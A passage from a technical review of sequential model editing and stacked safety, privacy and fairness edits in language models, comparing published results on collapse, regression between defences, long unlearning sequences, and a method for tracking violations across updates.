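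Locality scores from different papers are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the REVIVE filter, report a score of 89.7 percent on CounterFact for the unedited LLaMA3. They appear to test only whether the model finds the true answer more probable than the false one inserted by the edit, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. After 10,000 MEMIT edits with REVIVE, the score was 62.2 percent. They count this as an improvement because MEMIT alone scored 48.1 percent, but the filtered model had lost over two thirds of its margin above chance.

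Scoring a model on a choice between two answers also hides collapse. Without REVIVE, MEMIT succeeded on 62.3 percent of its CounterFact edits when scored this way, but on only 0.08 percent of its ZsRE edits, where guessing doesn't help.

Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after editing, which requires no reference answers. Their measures tracked the strength of the penalty for disturbing other knowledge much more closely than the standard scores did.

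### Weight norms that rise and fall

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with editors that ignore earlier edits, the size of the weight matrix oscillated strongly, especially in GPT-J, rather than growing steadily. It sometimes fell substantially from one edit to the next. The experiments could not have shown whether this oscillation was a limit cycle, because Liu and colleagues made only one pass through the edits.

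A repeated norm doesn't prove that the edits are cycling, because very different weight matrices can have the same norm. Even compatible edits can make the norm rise and fall, since a plain projection reduces it whenever the current output for the edit's key is larger in magnitude than the target. To test for a cycle, a researcher would have to repeat the sequence of edits and compare the full weight matrices saved after the same edit in each pass.

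### Why studies of the same method disagree

AlphaEdit appears in four of the studies, with very different results:

| Study | Model | Facts | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | CounterFact | one at a time | fails by about 2,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | ZsRE | 10,000, in groups of 100 | 90.6% success |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | ZsRE | 20,000, in groups of 100 | 86.1% success |
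| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | FEVER | 20,000, in groups of 100 | 6.4% success |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistral-7B | ZsRE | 20,000, in groups of 100 | 0% success |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | ZsRE | the full test set, in sequence | 69.5% success |

The last row comes from *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). FEVER is a collection of claims to judge as true or false.

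Group size seems to explain part of the difference. With 100 edits per group, 20,000 edits require 200 weight updates, and the method solves for each group jointly. The clearest comparison is for RLEdit on Llama-3-8B with ZsRE, where Ma and colleagues found 91.1 percent success after 20,000 edits in groups of 100, while Liu and colleagues found no success after 6,000 single edits. The two teams may have configured the method differently, but a gap this large suggests that the number of updates matters more than the number of facts.

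How many edits a model survives also depends on which facts are edited. Before any editing, LLaMA3 scored 35.7 percent on the ZsRE edits in Zhang and colleagues' test but only 7.0 percent on CounterFact, so a ZsRE edit may need a smaller change on average. Results also depend on the model, since AlphaEdit scored zero on Mistral-7B for all four of Ma and colleagues' datasets.

Edits can also succeed at a high rate while damaging a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested edited LLaMA3 models on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks. Scores fell to nearly zero within 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With the REVIVE filter, the edited models kept an average of 86 percent of their original performance after 10,000 edits. In runs of up to 20,000 edits, the filter still gave large gains over the unfiltered methods.

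### Whether early edits help later ones

Ma and colleagues used editors with lifelong normalisation to apply the second half of a long sequence of edits, both with and without the first half before it. The later edits succeeded more often when the earlier ones had come first.

This contradicts the idea that every edit uses up part of a fixed capacity. But the benefit probably comes from the running statistics that earlier edits provide. On Mistral-7B with 20,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a benchmark based on real changes to Wikidata, removing StableEdit's warm-up edits lowered success only from 78.9 to 77.0 percent. In tests on ZsRE and FEVER, replacing the warm-up edits with unrelated medical facts changed the scores by an average of 0.43 points. A developer should therefore not expect early fixes to make later ones safer under an editor that keeps no such statistics.

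Removing the normalisation seems to have left the edits with almost no effect. In the WikiBigEdit experiment, success fell to 39.13 percent, compared with 39.14 percent for the unedited Mistral, and the locality score also returned almost exactly to its unedited value. The paper reports this as a dramatic collapse, but the experiment shows only that the method needs normalisation to make edits work, not that normalisation prevents damage.

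The longest runs compare StableEdit with its predecessor UltraEdit. Success on WikiBigEdit fell as the number of edits grew:

| Model | UltraEdit, 17,000 edits | UltraEdit, 500,000 edits | StableEdit, 17,000 edits | StableEdit, 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.0% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% | 69.0% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-J | 73.8% | 66.5% | 75.1% | 71.5% |

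Ma and colleagues also ran both methods on up to two million edits from another benchmark, UltraEditBench. This is far more than the model could store exactly, since each edited matrix in LLaMA3-8B can hold at most 14,336 independent keys. The edits probably survive because the test requires only that the right token be the most probable one, so an edit can pass without being stored exactly.

The locality score rose during these runs. Llama-3-8B scored 38.9 percent before editing and 52.3 percent after 500,000 UltraEdit edits. The rise may be an improvement, but it shows that the edits changed the model's answers to unrelated questions, since the score would otherwise have stayed the same. Those answers moved closer to the reference answers, perhaps because the model had learned the benchmark's style. The GLUE results for Llama-3-8B stay close to the unedited model's, but they stop at 30,000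 edits, so they don't measure general abilities at 500,000.

### Weight editing against retrieval

Ren and colleagues conclude, much more pessimistically, that editing a model's weights consistently damages its core abilities. They had models write full answers, and a second model judged whether the meaning was right. They also tested portability, which is whether a model can reason from an edited fact, for example to answer the reverse question.

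Their comparison method, SCR, leaves the weights unchanged. It stores each new fact as text and places the relevant ones in the prompt when a question comes in. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, sequential editing on ZsRE gave these results:

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Locality score | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
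| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 38% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

The success rates are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only about 100 facts, but the gap between SCR and weight editing is too large to be noise. AlphaEdit roughly halved the locality score, while SCR and GRACE left it unchanged.

The results on reasoning vary more by editing method than the paper's conclusion reflects. After 10 edits, average accuracy on mathematics had dropped by 2.7 points with ROME and 8.4 points with RECT, and after 100 edits it was nearly zero with both. Models edited with AlphaEdit lost very little accuracy even after 100 edits, and improved slightly on some tests. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and caution against reading their findings as a complete rejection of weight editing.

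Ren and colleagues report no experiments with a batch-equivalent rule, lifelong normalisation or REVIVE, the methods behind the most optimistic results. Ma and colleagues tested general abilities on GLUE, whose tasks need only a short answer and no long chain of reasoning. Both papers' results could therefore be correct for the methods and tasks they cover. Testing a model edited with StableEdit on Ren and colleagues' mathematics tests after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits would do most to settle the dispute.

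Methods that put edits in the prompt do not always outperform methods that change the weights. Liu and colleagues compared their rule with IKE, which places worked examples of an edit before the question. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B, IKE succeeded on all the original prompts but only 51.2 percent of the paraphrases. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit succeeded on 92.5 percent of the original prompts and 71.4 percent of the paraphrases. IKE also took four times as long on LLaMA3. On GPT-J, a weaker model, IKE's success on the original prompts fell to 75.3 percent. Retrieval avoids interference in the weights, but it depends on finding the right text and on the model following it.

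Weight edits can also fail in reasoning models. Ren and colleagues found cases where an edited model began with the correct new answer and then reasoned its way back to the old one. They also found that AlphaEdit did much worse when an edit described a whole event, with several people and attributes, instead of a single fact.

### Successive edits to code models

*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues, 2025) studies edits that reflect changes to the functions a program can call, such as a new name or a reordered list of arguments. The benchmark contains 140 of these changes, and the researchers judged each edit by running the code the edited model wrote.

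After cumulative edits with MEMIT, PMET, ROME or the related method MALMEN, none of the three code models passed any tests, including those on functions that no edit had changed. Models edited by fine-tuning a limited set of weights solved 26 to 42 percent of the problems involving changed functions and 33 to 40 percent of the others within five attempts. With GRACE, which keeps the weights frozen, the models solved 52 to 58 percent and 81 to 95 percent, respectively.

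Running the code also showed that some successes didn't come from the edit. After single edits to CodeLlama, the fine-tuned model solved 40 percent of one group of problems, 17 percent by using the changed function correctly and 23 percent by avoiding it. GRACE solved 41 percent, including 28 percent by avoiding the function. Its good results therefore partly reflect how little it changes the model. In Liu and colleagues' test with 10,000 facts, GRACE likewise succeeded on every original prompt but on only 13.8 percent of the paraphrases.

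A broken model can get a perfect score on an easy test, such as whether its code compiles. After successive PMET edits, CodeQwen wrote long strings of repeated "def", which Python can accept as a valid name. Within five attempts, it produced code that compiled for every problem, but none of that code worked.

### Lenient scoring

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much of the reported success of model editing comes from how edits are scored. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits could not affect the results. On ordinary questions that Llama-2-7B had previously got wrong, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent reported in earlier papers.

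They traced the gap to four practices in the usual test:

- It asks exactly the same question that the edit used, without instructions or other context.
- It feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. This is called teacher forcing.
- It cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything false that the model would add.
- It gives partial credit for matching tokens.

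Teacher forcing and cutting off the output inflated the results most. Both use the correct answer, which isn't available when a model is in use. On Llama-2-7B with ZsRE, ROME's success rate fell from 96 to 74 percent under the stricter test. The rate for WISE, which stores edits in a separate part of the network, fell from nearly 100 to 14 percent. WISE and GRACE often gave the right answer and then continued with something wrong.

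When the researchers applied 1,000 edits in sequence, average success under the stricter test fell to about 10 percent. More recent editors might do better, but their long runs need the same kind of test. On ZsRE, Ma and colleagues report 86.1 percent success for AlphaEdit and Zhang and colleagues report 90.6 percent, but Ren and colleagues report 69.5 percent on a free-answer test. The models and numbers of edits differ, so the difference in scoring may explain only part of the gap.

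### Why models collapse

Liu and colleagues attribute collapse to weight growth. In their experiments, editing success and general ability fell as the weights moved away from their original values, and rules that made the weights grow more slowly lasted longer. Zhang and colleagues measured one GPT-J matrix during 10,000 MEMIT edits. The sum of the absolute values of its entries rose about sixfold, while the square root of the sum of their squares rose about 200-fold. Even growth would have raised both by the same factor, so a small share of the entries must have become very large.

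Growth is easy to monitor, but it doesn't explain which changes are harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that edits do harm by disturbing the dominant directions of the weight matrix, the ones it amplifies most. They applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA3 in 20 rounds of 100. The model worked well for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they had started.

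The timing does not fully support this explanation. The measure of the dominant part as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model's behaviour had already been getting worse for several rounds. A developer using it as an alarm would have been warned too late.

REVIVE's success is stronger evidence, because the filter is designed to protect the dominant directions. It raised MEMIT's success on 10,000 ZsRE edits from 0.08 to 83.5 percent. But the filter also prevented nearly all the weight growth, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A useful control would limit growth by the same amount without protecting any particular direction.

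Ren and colleagues propose a third cause, which concerns the activations instead of the weights. Suppose that a model's activations usually vary by about 100 units along one direction and by 0.01 along another. If an edit shifts both by 1, the first changes by 1 percent of its usual variation and the second by 100 times its usual variation. In general, the relative change along direction $k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

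where $c_k$ is the shift that the edit causes, $n$ is the number of sample inputs, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the activations along that direction. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest $\sigma_k$ was about 128 million times the smallest. A single edit often pushed $R_k$ above 1 in many directions.

If every edit shifts a weak direction the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits. But Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions also move quickly as edits accumulate, so this calculation soon stops applying, and the real damage may be worse.

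A large relative change in a weak direction may not affect behaviour, because the model may make little use of that direction. Ren and colleagues therefore compared $R_k$ with editing performance at successive points in the sequence. The rank correlation with success was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which was not statistically significant. Distortion tends to rise and performance tends to fall as edits accumulate, so even the strong correlations would appear if neither caused the other.

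The explanations based on dominant and weak directions seem to contradict each other, but they concern different objects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random changes to the weak channels of a weight matrix did almost no harm, whereas Ren and colleagues consider weak directions in the activations the most fragile. A weak channel need not correspond to a weak direction, but the practical advice could still conflict. REVIVE moves edits into a matrix's weak channels, whose outputs are probably small. If those outputs lie along weak directions of the activations, the filter would concentrate the changes where Ren and colleagues expect the greatest distortion. REVIVE's good results suggest that this does not cause severe damage, at least on the tasks tested.

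Plots of the models' internal representations fit all three explanations. Zhang and colleagues compared the representations of 1,000 factual prompts before and after 20,000 edits. AlphaEdit shifted them noticeably, while MEMIT with REVIVE kept them close to where they started. Ma and colleagues found a similar contrast between StableEdit and older methods. Both teams used two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, which can distort distances. The drift could also be either a cause or a symptom of collapse.

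### What carries over to safety edits

Nearly all this evidence comes from edits to facts, and the models are small, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The specific limits, such as 2,000 edits for AlphaEdit, are therefore not a reliable guide to how many safety edits a large commercial model can survive.

The shape of the decline is more likely to carry over. Several methods worked well for hundreds or thousands of edits and then failed within a short span, so success over the first 50 fixes is weak evidence about the next 50. The advantage of solving for edits jointly should also carry over, because it follows from the geometry and does not depend on the edits being facts. Training on ten fixes together will probably do less damage than shipping ten separate updates.

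Safety edits may be easier to stack than factual edits in one respect. Refusals can vary in wording and tend to push the model in the same direction, whereas unrelated facts each need their own output. This advantage disappears when a later edit has to restore answers to harmless questions that resemble the refused ones.

Safety edits are harder in other respects, because a factual edit concerns one subject, while a safety edit has to cover every way of making a harmful request. After 10,000 edits on Qwen3-8B, even the batch-equivalent rule failed on about half of the paraphrased prompts. That failure rate may be tolerable for a fact that users look up occasionally, but it would be poor for a refusal, since an attacker can keep rephrasing the request until one version works.

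Collapse is also easier to miss in safety tests than in tests of facts, where a model that has lost a fact gives a wrong answer and fails. A model that can only repeat "def" would get a perfect score on a test that counts harmful responses, because it never produces one.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the long experiments mostly concern direct edits to a few matrices, while developers usually make safety edits by fine-tuning, often across many layers. The results for fine-tuning conflict. It failed within 300 edits in Liu and colleagues' experiment but outlasted direct editing in Chhetri and colleagues'. A safety team would normally mix earlier edits or ordinary conversations into the training data, but neither experiment did.

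## Testing whether a new safety edit has weakened an old one

Experiments with safety edits stack far fewer edits than experiments with factual edits. In the broadest one, Meng and colleagues applied two edits in sequence and repeated the first edit's test after the second. They used six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, and applied every ordered pair with different aims to six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 144 combinations.

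### Pairs of defences

The safety defences were DPO and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains the model to stay safe despite small disturbances to the numerical form of its input. For privacy, negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the model less likely to produce the text it should forget, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for that text towards a random target. For fairness, Unbias unlearns stereotyped associations, and task-vector editing (TV) trains a copy of the model to be more biased and subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change. Each model first learned facts about fictitious authors to give the privacy defences something to remove.

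The safety score is the share of 404 harmful prompts that get a harmful response. The privacy score measures how much of a memorised answer the model can still reproduce, and the fairness score measures how far its preference for stereotyped sentences is from an even split. On all three, a higher score means more risk.

Let $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the score for the first defence's risk at the start, after the first defence and after the second. The relative regression rate is

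$$\text{RRR} = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{S_0 - S_1},$$

the fraction of the first defence's gain that the second reverses. A rate of 1 means that the risk is back where it started, and a negative rate means that the second defence reduced it further. In the smallest Llama model, DPO lowered the safety score from 0.6535 to 0.4670, and NPO then raised it to 0.5095. The rate is

$$\frac{0.5095 - 0.4670}{0.6535 - 0.4670} = \frac{0.0425}{0.1865} = 0.228,$$

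so NPO reversed nearly a quarter of DPO's gain.

Meng and colleagues count a conflict when the rate is positive and the second defence reduces its own target risk. This happened in 57 of the 144 pairs: 30 of the 48 that began with a fairness defence, 18 of the 48 with safety first and 9 of the 48 with privacy first. The later defence reduced its own target risk in every pair where the earlier protection weakened, so a developer who tested only the newest edit would have approved all 57. Many of the conflicts are slight, as the definition sets no minimum size and the rate is below 0.1 in 26 of them.

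The low count for privacy may be partly due to the test's limited sensitivity. After NPO, both Gemma models had a privacy score of 0.0306. This value recurs so often in the results that it is probably the lowest possible score. If so, a later defence could restore a little of the forgotten text without changing the score.

CAT weakened the earlier fairness defence in all 12 cases, at rates from 0.188 to 0.724. DPO, the other safety defence, did so in 5 of 12. The size of the update may explain part of the difference, since CAT used a learning rate 200 times that of DPO.

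The same pair of edits can behave very differently in related models. When NPO followed DPO, the rate was 0.697 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and −0.314 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Conflicts appeared in 13 of the 24 pairs on the smaller Gemma model and in 3 of 24 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

General benchmarks showed almost none of this. No pair of edits lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 3.1 points. When NPO followed DPO in the smaller Gemma model, harmful responses rose from 40.5 to 51.9 percent, yet the final MMLU score was only 0.4 points below that of the undefended model. NPO's result on its own test also looked excellent, with the privacy score falling from 0.98 to 0.05.

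Meng and colleagues trained each pair of defences only once, so some of the conflicts might disappear or change sign with another random seed. They also never stacked two defences with the same aim, such as two refusal edits, which is probably the most common case in practice.

### What the regression rate leaves out

A high rate doesn't always mean a large rise in risk. The highest rate, 0.798, came from Unbias after DPO in the smaller Gemma model, where harmful responses rose by 13 points. TV after CAT in the larger Qwen model had a rate of only 0.417, but harmful responses rose from 0.6 to 28.7 percent. A developer would surely worry more about the second case, so test results should include the raw scores alongside the rate.

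The rate can also mislead about order. In the small Llama model, RMU after DPO had a rate of 0.310, while DPO after RMU had a rate of −0.058. It looks as if RMU should come first. But the two rates concern different protections, safety in one order and privacy in the other, and the final models tell another story:

| Model and order | Regression rate | Harmful responses at the end | Privacy score at the end |
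|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, DPO then RMU | 0.310 | 52.5% | 0.066 |
| Llama 1B, RMU then DPO | −0.058 | 55.5% | 0.036 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO then NPO | 0.697 | 51.9% | 0.051 |
| Gemma 2B, NPO then DPO | 0.000 | 60.8% | 0.031 |

In both models, the order of edits without a conflict ended with more harmful responses. On the Llama model, DPO reduced risk by 18.7 points when applied first but by only 8.3 points when applied after RMU. The rate measures damage to the earlier edit, but not whether the earlier edit makes the later one less effective.

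Gemma ended up less safe than it was before any defence was applied, even though each defence passed its own test and the rate was zero. The undefended model gave harmful responses to 56.9 percent of the prompts. NPO, a privacy defence, raised this to 80.8 percent, and DPO then lowered it only to 60.8 percent. To catch this, a developer has to run the safety tests before making any safety edit and also compare later scores with that baseline.

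### Why a later defence undoes an earlier one

Meng and colleagues examined the models' activations in 11 of the pairs to look for a cause. For each layer, they estimated a risk direction, which for safety was the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They kept only the directions along which a small push made risky output more likely.

They then tested whether a defence depends on its changes along this direction. In the defended model, they reset a layer's activations along the direction to their values before the defence and left everything else alone. If risky output became more likely again, the defence depended on the change in that layer.

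The last step compares the two defences. For a given prompt and layer, let $a$ be the first defence's shift along the direction and $b$ the second's. The compatibility score is

$$\frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2},$$

summed over test prompts and over the layers that support both defences. If the first defence moved every activation by 2 and the second moved each one back by 1, the score would be −0.5.

The score was negative in all eight pairs where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. If the three positive scores had fallen at random among the 11 pairs, they would have matched the results perfectly once in 165 times, but Meng and colleagues chose the pairs themselves. One of the eight also needed a different rule because no layer supported both defences.

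The size of the score hardly predicts the damage. NPO after DPO in the smaller Gemma model scored −0.05 and reversed 70 percent of the gain, while CAT after NPO in the larger Qwen model scored −1.32 and reversed under 5 percent. The resetting experiments show that the first defence relied on these shifts, but they don't prove that the opposing shifts caused the loss. CTDR, a repair method that penalises opposing shifts during training, is a more direct test of that link.

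### Overlap between kinds of refusal

Edits with similar aims may interfere even more. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, using five kinds of refused request: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy. They compared the model's activations on each request under two instructions, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly. For each category, the main directions in which the differences in activations vary form a small subspace, usually two-dimensional.

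Much of the apparent similarity between categories came from directions related to the general decision to refuse or comply. After removing those, Sharma and colleagues measured what remained with the principal angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ between two subspaces:

$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac12\left(\cos^2\theta_1 + \cos^2\theta_2\right).$$

One experiment tested for side effects by removing one category's subspace from the activations and measuring how far the model's preference for refusing over complying shifted in every category. In Llama-3-8B, the average shift was 4.06 for that category and 3.71 for the others. Removing random subspaces of the same size had effects 147 to 319 times weaker across three models.

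The side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and explicit ones, but removing the subspaces for those requests had little effect on deceptive ones. A developer should therefore test both directions, since edit B may affect edit A even if A doesn't affect B.

Overlap alone was a poor predictor of how strongly removing one category affected the others. Average overlap was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, but in both models the effect on other categories was more than 90 percent of the effect on the removed category. Strong side effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the removed one was also close to the general decision to refuse.

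Projection theory gives another reason to be cautious about a single overlap score. An overlap of 0.5 can come from angles of 0 and 90 degrees, where one compatible linear edit leaves another fully intact, or from two angles of 45 degrees, where a single pass does the most damage.

The experiment probably overstates how much a typical safety edit would affect other categories. The subspaces that Sharma and colleagues removed still contained the general refuse-or-comply directions, so removing them was almost certain to affect every category. They also deleted parts of the activations, whereas fine-tuning usually makes smaller changes.

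### Mixing editing, unlearning and compression

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* showed in 2024 that the order of different kinds of update matters. The researchers scored each pair of updates to Llama3-8B in both orders. Order-free error is 1 minus the better of the two scores, and order sensitivity is the difference between them.

When fine-tuned factual edits were combined with gradient difference, an unlearning method that also trains on text to be kept, the edits succeeded about 99 percent of the time in one order and 32 percent in the other (order-free error 0.01, order sensitivity 0.67). With RMU as the unlearning method, order sensitivity was at most 0.01 for all three editors, so the choice of method can matter more than the fact that two updates are combined.

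Compressing a model changes its weights and can undo a safety edit. In one experiment that combined MEMIT edits with a pruning method that sets a quarter of the weights to zero, the order of the two steps changed edit success by 24 points but barely affected MMLU scores. A developer who compresses a model before release should therefore run the safety tests on the compressed version.

### Stacks of three or more

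The longest published test of different safety edits appears to be three edits long. Arif and colleagues trained a learned prefix for Llama-2-7B first to reduce toxic language, then to reduce gender bias and finally to refuse harmful requests. On 120 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the toxic rate went as follows:

| Stage | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| No prefix | 100% |
| After the toxicity patch | 43% |
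| After the bias patch | 58% |
| After the refusal patch | 85% |

The corresponding regression rates are 0.26 after the second patch and 0.74 after the third. Sampling noise can't explain changes this large, since repeating the single-patch toxicity tests with another random seed moved the rates by at most 1.2 points. The newest patch still worked well, and the model responded safely to 94 percent of harmful requests. Mixing toxicity examples into the bias training didn't change the toxic rate, which was 58 percent either way.

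Three data points from one model, with the patches applied in one order, don't establish a trend. The prefix has only 50 trained vectors, which may have been too few to hold all the patches, whereas a full set of weights would have room for them. But giving each patch its own vectors and freezing the earlier ones didn't help, and the toxic rate then reached 93 percent.

Safety scores can easily be misleading. In one control, the bias patch alone cut the toxic rate to zero, although nobody had trained it to do so. Text quality also fell sharply, and Arif and colleagues warn against counting this as a real improvement.

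Repeated rounds of similar safety training may do less damage. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), each round added a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to the weights, to teach the model to refuse newly discovered attacks. Safety improved steadily with little loss of general ability. When full-parameter DPO was used instead of the adapters, Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell severely.

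### Long sequences of unlearning

Unlearning provides much longer stacks, because deletion requests keep arriving and resemble one another. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, had a model unlearn five sets of facts about fictitious authors in turn. Because the sets were similar, the model had already partly forgotten each later set before it was due to be unlearned. For a similar amount of forgetting, unlearning the sets in sequence also damaged the model's other abilities more than unlearning each one from the original model, and the damage per set grew as the sequence went on.

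A true projection would move the weights less when a requirement is already partly met, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent takes larger steps as the model forgets. In a simple classifier that gives the unwanted answer probability $p$, each step is proportional to $1 - p$, which grows as $p$ falls, so the training has no natural stopping point.

A method can also look fine on the first request and fail soon afterwards. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model received four requests to unlearn news articles. Under one setting, its score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 0.473 after the first request to 0.415, 0.103 and 0.061 after the next three. The standard method that this setting modified scored almost the same after the first request, 0.475, but still scored 0.298 after the fourth. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026)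 found that two common methods, including NPO, also began with moderately strong scores and then deteriorated significantly.

The longest test covers 300 requests. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, used synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful texts, where "harmful" mostly means things like rumours. They compared each edited model with one that had never seen the deleted texts. On the texts to be kept, a score of 1 means that the two performed equally well. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were:

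| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept texts | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed outputs on kept texts | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ALKN, from Wuerkaixi and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
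| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

FIT, the paper's own method, skips redundant parts of a request, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request and edits only the most relevant quarter of the layers. Its score dropped early and then stayed level. ALKN's score declined slowly, and plain gradient ascent had collapsed before the first measurement. Gradient ascent combined with training on kept texts recovered from a score near zero. A model can therefore sometimes recover from a very low score if later updates also train on ordinary material.

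Here too, a general benchmark did not show much of the damage. After 300 requests with NPO, the model had lost nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to keep, but it still scored 58.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 66.0 percent for the reference model.

This sequence is long enough to show a trend in one kind of edit, on texts the model had recently learned. It doesn't show what happens to a particular early request, because a single score covers the forgotten texts together at each stage. Nobody seems to have published a sequence long enough to show a trend in stacks that mix refusals, privacy fixes and bias corrections.

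### Keeping a table of violations

Without such evidence, a developer has to measure each stack directly. *ICCU* (2026) sets three goals for a sequence of unlearning requests: the final behaviour shouldn't depend on the order, a new request shouldn't undo an earlier one, and general ability shouldn't decline. A developer can check for undone requests and lost ability after every update, but checking whether order matters means rebuilding the stack in another order, which is rarely practical. Some methods avoid the issue by treating the edits as an unordered set. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains 50 unlearning adapters separately from the same original model and then combines them. Three different orders gave identical results.

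Developers first need to keep every old test. For each edit, they should save the test prompts, scoring rules and sampling settings unchanged, including paraphrases not used in training. If someone later trains on those prompts to restore the edit, the prompts are no longer a fair test and need replacing.

After every update, the developer runs all the tests and records the results in a table with one row per edit and one column per update. Write $V_{i,j}$ for the violation of edit $i$ after update $j$, for example the share of its test prompts that fail. The entry $V_{i,i}$ shows how well the edit worked when it was new, and the entries to its right show what later updates did to it. Forgetting after update $n$ is then

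$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_{i,n}.$$

The average can hide a serious failure. If 49 old edits hold perfectly and one fails on half its prompts, average forgetting is only 1 percent, so the developer should also look at the worst row. It also helps to fill in the entries to the left of $V_{i,i}$ where a test already exists. Those entries would have shown that NPO had already made the small Gemma model less safe before anyone applied DPO.

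The table also needs rows for things that no single edit protects. One is a general benchmark, preferably one that requires some long answers, since a damaged model may still do well on multiple-choice questions. Another is a set of harmless questions that resemble the refused ones, to catch over-refusal. A third is a check that the output is coherent.

Testing a new edit on a similar model is no substitute for testing it on the model itself, because two models can pass the same tests and still react differently to the next edit. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that two copies of a model that had learned the same material in different orders gave nearly identical predictions, then diverged when the researchers applied the same unlearning procedure to both.

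### Telling a real loss from noise

Scores vary from run to run, so the developer needs a tolerance for each test. Running the same model several times with different sampling seeds shows how much of a change is sampling noise. Training the new edit several times shows how much the outcome depends on chance during training. Variation between training runs matters for judging whether two edits generally conflict, but a release decision should depend on how the exact weights that will ship perform.

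Running the same prompts before and after an update makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the prompts whose outcome changes carry information. If $b$ prompts newly fail and $c$ newly pass, a standard measure of the evidence is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

In the DPO-then-NPO example, the safety score rose by the equivalent of about 17 of the 404 prompts. If 20 prompts had got worse and 3 better, $z$ would be 3.5, strong evidence of a real loss. If 97 had got worse and 80 better, the net change would be the same but $z$ would be only 1.3, which could easily be chance.

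Testing a long stack of edits also produces false alarms. If each of 50 tests raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a harmless update will trigger 2.5 false alarms on average. The developer can require stronger evidence from each test, or rerun the tests that raised an alarm on fresh prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per test, only about one harmless update in 20 would trigger any alarm, but detecting small losses would then take more prompts.

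The allowed loss should be measured from when the edit was first made. Suppose a developer allows a drop of 2 points from the previous version, and each update lowers an old edit's score by 1 point. After 30 updates, the edit has lost 30 points without ever failing the check.

### Four patterns in the table

The figures below are invented and track the oldest edit, A, through six updates. In the settling and cycling cases, the developer alternates between A and B, starting with A. In the silent conflict and collapse cases, the developer applies A first, then a new edit at each later update. In every case, the newest edit passes its own test.

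| Pattern | Percentage shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | A's prompts that fail | 2 | 18 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| | General benchmark | 70 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Cycling | A's prompts that fail | 2 | 25 | 2 | 24 | 2 | 25 |
| | General benchmark | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Silent conflict | A's prompts that fail | 2 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
| | General benchmark | 70 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
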